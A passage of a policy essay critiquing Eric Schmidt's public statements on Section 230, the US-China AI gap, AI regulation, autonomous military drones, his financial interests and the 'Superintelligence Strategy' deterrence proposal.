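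Section 230 is the US provision that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Schmidt dated it to "roughly 1994", but Congress passed it in 1996, two years before Google was founded. He said he had been among those who asked for the exemption, and that nobody then had any idea how people would use the internet. He thought the exemption no longer made sense as it stood. He wanted to keep it but add exceptions for the worst cases, where there is real harm to people, especially the young.

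Courts have since moved some way in his direction. Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. This matters because the law helped platforms mainly by ending weak cases before they became expensive. The same month, a federal court in San Jose refused to block the California law on children's feeds, which requires parental consent for personalized recommendations and limits them to an hour a day by default. Techdirt objects that the San Jose court protected a platform's right to block speech but not its right to recommend it, which is close to Schmidt's distinction.

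Section 230 may still protect platforms in cases about young people. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* describes Meta's attempt to overturn a Los Angeles verdict against it and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta argues that she was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms themselves. Schmidt would presumably answer that the platforms chose which content to show her.

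Isaacson then asked whether harm to democracy should also count. Schmidt thought that tribalism and misinformation were harming democracies, but he declined to make this a ground for liability because he doubted that people would ever agree on what is true. He said an open debate was "probably not going to destroy democracy". In March 2023, by contrast, he had expected the same forces to destroy politics. Without that ground for liability, his new remedy would often not cover the racist video he had started with, unless someone could identify a particular person it had hurt.

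His caution was reasonable, because a court can examine what happened to one teenager much more easily than what happened to a democracy. But rules about ranking don't have to depend on whether posts are true. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings by moving hostile posts down the feed, without deleting them or checking whether they were accurate. Someone still has to decide what counts as hostile, and politicians would fight over that too. That dispute may be easier to settle, because the researchers used eight published criteria and found no significant difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans.

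## China, war and how much to regulate AI development

Schmidt wanted new exceptions to platforms' legal protection, but in 2024 he wanted companies to develop AI as fast as they could. His reason was China, which had worried him much less the year before.

In the PBS transcript from March 2023, Schmidt called China a strong competitor that was ahead in 5G, financial services and batteries but behind American and British companies in language models. He didn't fully understand why, but one possible reason he gave was that language models are unpredictable, so the Chinese government couldn't be sure a public chatbot would avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department had barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Schmidt thought these restrictions would slow China down, "but not by much".

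By December 2024, Schmidt had changed his mind about how far China trailed the United States in AI. He told Isaacson that on a trip to China with Kissinger a year and a half earlier, he was convinced the country was about two years behind, and that he was wrong. Three weeks before that interview, he had gone further on CNN, saying that China had released three models in a month that were as powerful as the American ones.

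Schmidt was right to correct himself, but he overcorrected. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap was never longer than 14 months or shorter than four. His estimate of two years was therefore too long even in 2023, and China had not caught up in 2024.

### How far behind China is now

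Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI models in 2026 seem to conflict, partly because some are in percentages and others in months. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the difference in performance at 2.7 percent, and China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, puts it at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. When all the top models score well on a test, a difference of a few points can represent many months of work.

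The strongest Chinese model of the fall was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points on a broad index of ability, fourth among 215 models. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had beaten OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a lower score of 46 or 47, which is 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

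China seems to be further behind in hacking, which matters more to national security than most benchmarks do. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) describes a British and American government test in which Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, scored 32.2 percent and the top US models averaged 76.2 percent. A reasonable overall estimate is that China's best public models are four to nine months behind. Nobody outside the companies can make the same comparison for unreleased models.

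Schmidt's "not by much" proved largely right for about two years. xAI's Grok 3 and DeepSeek's R1, released a month apart in early 2025, scored about the same, though Epoch estimates that xAI used almost 90 times as much computing power to train its model. That gap is extreme, but Anthropic also used about eight times as much as DeepSeek to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored only slightly higher than R1.

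The restrictions may now be hurting China more. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists export controls among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. EconoTimes reported in November that limits on computing could delay Moonshot's next release by six months or more. Chips will also matter more if AI does the research, since a company with seven times the chips can run roughly seven times as many automated researchers.

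### Cooperation and the CERN idea

Isaacson asked in 2023 whether the two countries would cooperate on AI or fall into an arms race. Schmidt replied by summarizing Chinese industries and did not address cooperation.

He had been more forthcoming in 2021. On the Hoover Institution podcast, he complained about people who make "Cold War pronouncements" and said America was competing with China but not at war with it. He thought ending all trade would be crazy, and gave the example of Apple, which made its products in Shenzhen. He said Apple and the Chinese government would each have liked to be rid of the other, but they needed each other, so they found a way to work together.

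In 2024 Schmidt said he had spent years hoping for collaboration. Many people in his industry wanted countries to develop advanced AI together, in an equivalent of CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva. He said twice that there was "just no scenario" in which this could happen, because of political tensions and the conflict over values.

He was probably right about a joint laboratory, which would require the United States to share its best models with a country to which it won't sell its best chips. But almost any other form of cooperation would be less demanding. On 16 November 2024, four weeks before the interview, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which didn't require either side to share technology. Schmidt didn't mention the agreement, though he moved toward the same idea the following July, when he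 told a conference in Shanghai that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

### The case for innovating first

Isaacson asked whether China's progress was an argument against too much regulation at home. Schmidt's answer, pieced together from the PBS transcript, was that whoever builds superintelligence first may hold an advantage for decades, that China is close, and that rules slow innovation, so America should innovate as quickly as it can and repair the harms as they appear. He expected people to object that this would violate their privacy, and replied, "We'll deal with that if it happens."

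The first step is doubtful because technological leads tend to disappear, as Schmidt's own statements illustrate. He had told the Hoover Institution that software "leaks", and by 2024 he believed that a two-year lead was gone. He would probably answer that self-improvement changes this. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI takes over the research and doubles its pace. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. The follower then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but each month now brings twice as much progress. This could be an enormous advantage, but it would not last for decades unless the leader used it to stop the follower, for instance by crippling its data centers. Schmidt didn't explain how a monopoly would last that long.

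The second step is true, but it doesn't clearly favor haste. With a lead of about seven months, an American company could spend a month on safety testing before a release and stay ahead, especially since it could keep training its next model during the tests. Racing can also lead the competitor to speed up. In 2021 Schmidt recalled being present when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion at Go, and he said the defeat had spurred China to act. He would probably reply that China is now committed whatever America does, and that a few months could be decisive once self-improvement begins.

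China is the obvious counterexample to the third step, because it was catching up under stricter rules than America's. Schmidt told Isaacson that Chinese restrictions come only "after the fact", so a company can do what it wants until it does something really bad and the police arrest someone. He was wrong about public chatbots. Under China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, a company offering the public a service that could influence opinion has to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this works as approval before launch. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie to the press in March 2023, a week before Schmidt's first interview, but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies to test their models on at least 2,000 questions and get acceptable answers to at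 least 90 percent of them.

Schmidt had recognized the problem in 2023, when he suggested that censorship was holding Chinese models back. His later description fits research much better than public products, because the measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. He could therefore reply that China leaves the important work alone. But that would mean regulation doesn't have to slow that work, and the argument would be about which rules to adopt.

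The last step is the weakest. Schmidt said that at Google, if something went wrong in the morning, "we would fix it by noon", and that the important thing is to prevent a repeat. This approach suits a search engine, but it works badly when a single failure is catastrophic, as with the engineered pathogens he had worried about in 2023, or when the company no longer controls the product. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the numbers that make up the model, on 4 November 2026, and it can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

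Even a quick security fix can help attackers, because software companies often publish it some time before it reaches users. Epoch's researchers gave such fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with public weights. Without human help, the model used them to break into six recent versions that lacked the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Bogaart and colleagues note that this kind of attack used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the best models.

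Schmidt didn't make an exception for pathogens when Isaacson asked him about regulation. He might answer that he had only consumer products in mind, since he mentioned them right after describing the Google rule, and that the government should handle pathogens separately. He did say that Western democracies weren't ready for what AI would do to wealth, access and privacy, and then added, "but let's make sure we win."

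### What the Trump administration did

Schmidt predicted that the incoming administration would start with no regulation and then set up a major project to understand the national security side of competition with China. The first part was correct, and fairly easy to predict because Trump had promised it. On 20 January 2025 he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Three days later he ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

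The second half came true in a form Schmidt did not describe. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the government's AI Safety Institute into CAISI and told it to assess foreign models as well as American ones. Its DeepSeek evaluation is therefore close to the study he had in mind, though smaller than a "major project". A year later the government began to restrain American companies. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in *Lawfare* called the result a licensing system in practice.

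Schmidt's laissez-faire period lasted about 17 months. The rivalry he gave as a reason for leaving companies alone may also lead to more control over them. If a model is as important to national security as he said, a government is unlikely to let the developer decide alone when to release it. But companies can't prepare for improvised controls, because nobody has written the rules down.

### War in milliseconds and the drones of Ukraine

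Besides biological weapons, Schmidt worried in 2023 about how fast AI could make war. He said AI systems could find weaknesses in computer networks in ways that people don't fully understand, and could speed up both attack and defense. He imagined North Korea attacking the United States, the United States striking back and China deciding that it was a bad time for a war, all within a millisecond. People can't decide that fast, so defenses would have to be on a "hair trigger" controlled by an AI that nobody fully understands.

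The millisecond is a figure of speech, since a signal takes tens of milliseconds to cross the Pacific. The problem is still real, but Schmidt conflated two kinds of response. If a machine mistakenly detects an attack, disconnecting the network may cause an expensive outage, but striking back may start a war. In 1983 a Soviet early warning system indicated that American missiles were on the way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm, but he needed minutes to work it out. Governments could automate the blocking of attacks and keep retaliation slow enough for a person to check the alarm.

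By December 2024, Schmidt's focus had shifted from computer networks to the battlefield. He said Ukraine, with no navy and no air force, had to improvise with simple drones that were turning into complex weapons. (It did have an air force, though a much smaller one than Russia's.) He had seen a soldier there drinking coffee at a screen while controlling a distant weapon. He concluded that armies should keep their people well back and put the weapons in front, with AI controlling a network of many kinds of drones.

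The soldier with the coffee is an example of remote control, but Schmidt was arguing for autonomy. Jamming is probably the missing step in his argument. A remotely piloted drone is useless when the enemy blocks its radio signal, whereas one that can recognize its target may be able to finish the attack alone. Both armies also use a cheaper solution, flying drones on long fiber-optic cables that nobody can jam. Autonomy also lets one soldier supervise many drones, when he could pilot only one or two. These are good military reasons for autonomy, but they also favor taking the person out of the decision.

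Asked whether humans need to be in the loop, Schmidt said the US rule was "a human in the loop or meaningful human control". The computer would draw up the battle plan, and a person would authorize it and take responsibility for mistakes. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, was looser. The version in force when he spoke, from January 2023, used neither phrase. It required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it allowed weapons that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action. Senior officials had to approve most such weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempted some defensive systems, and the deputy secretary of defense could waive the reviews in an urgent case. The United States had promised to keep a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons.

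Schmidt's own example shows how much this allows. If an officer approves a plan and 500 drones then choose their own targets, a human has authorized the battle without authorizing any of the individual killings.

Schmidt said Russia and China "do not have this doctrine". Neither country had the American directive, but both had endorsed human control in some form. In a 2021 position paper, China called for weapons to remain under human control, and it has supported a ban on fully autonomous ones. But it counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if, among other criteria, nobody can stop it once it has started, so the ban would cover very little. Russia has told UN negotiators that human control matters but that each state should decide how to exercise it, and it opposes a new treaty. The difference is smaller than Schmidt suggested, though either country might not honor its position in a war.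 The American rule would also not by itself prevent the *Dr. Strangelove* situation he feared, in which a weapon makes the decision on its own.

### Schmidt's business interests

Schmidt was building military drones when he told Isaacson that they were the future of war. *Forbes* had reported in January 2024 on White Stork, his secretive project to make AI-guided attack drones, and that spring he told Stanford students that he was now a licensed arms dealer. In July 2025 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, announced that Swift Beat, a Schmidt company, had agreed to supply hundreds of thousands of drones.

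He also had money in AI. In 2021 he took part in the first big funding round for Anthropic, whose constitution he almost certainly later cited as a reason for confidence. CNBC reported in 2022 that he had invested in AI start-ups while chairing the government's AI commission. He could be casual about such ties. He told the Hoover podcast that he had spent the morning reviewing "a quantum business which I'm associated with" before warning about China's lead in quantum communications.

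The PBS transcripts contain no disclosure of any of this. The hosts introduced Schmidt as the former chief executive of Google and, in 2024, as a co-author of *Genesis*. On CNN in November 2024, Fareed Zakaria told viewers that he advised Schmidt's philanthropic ventures, but he didn't mention the drones or the investments.

Viewers needed to know about Schmidt's financial interests to judge his advice, particularly on Ukraine, where he presented himself as an observer who had "spent lots of time there". Rules that slowed AI companies could have cost him money, and a shift to drones could make him some. These interests don't make him wrong. He had been urging the Pentagon to use more AI for years before he had a drone company, and people often invest in what they already believe in.

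### Superintelligence Strategy

Three months after the second interview, Schmidt gave a different answer on what to do about a race. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if a country tried to build a superintelligence that could dominate its rivals, those rivals would spy on the project, then sabotage the training with cyberattacks, and if necessary bomb the data centers. If every country expects this, none has much to gain from rushing to build superintelligence. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

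The paper also recommends keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists, and strengthening American production of chips and drones. It opposes a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because China would notice and respond. That is hard to reconcile with "let's make sure we win". In December 2024 Schmidt had treated a monopoly as something America should reach first, but now he was arguing that trying to get one would invite an attack.

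Analysts at the RAND Corporation soon questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for a visible attack, whereas the plan from Schmidt and his coauthors needs countries to strike first, based on a guess about what a rival's computers are doing. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so a country might bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Destroying a data center also would not destroy copies of the model elsewhere. Defenders of the plan can reply that countries would sabotage each other anyway, so it is better to agree on the signals in advance, and that even an uncertain threat makes governments more cautious. That may be true, but the plan would put rival governments on the kind of hair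 trigger that worried Schmidt in 2023.

In 2026 Schmidt was still worried about Chinese models, but now he also worried about who would use them. At Davos in January, he warned that Europe would come to rely on them unless it paid for its own, because American companies were mostly keeping their models closed while Chinese companies were giving theirs away. The remark attributed to him in September, that people should turn AI off once they can no longer understand it, is harder to reconcile with a race. A country that switches off its best model gives up the lead to any rival that leaves its own running. The advice would work only if both countries followed it and each had some way to check on the other.
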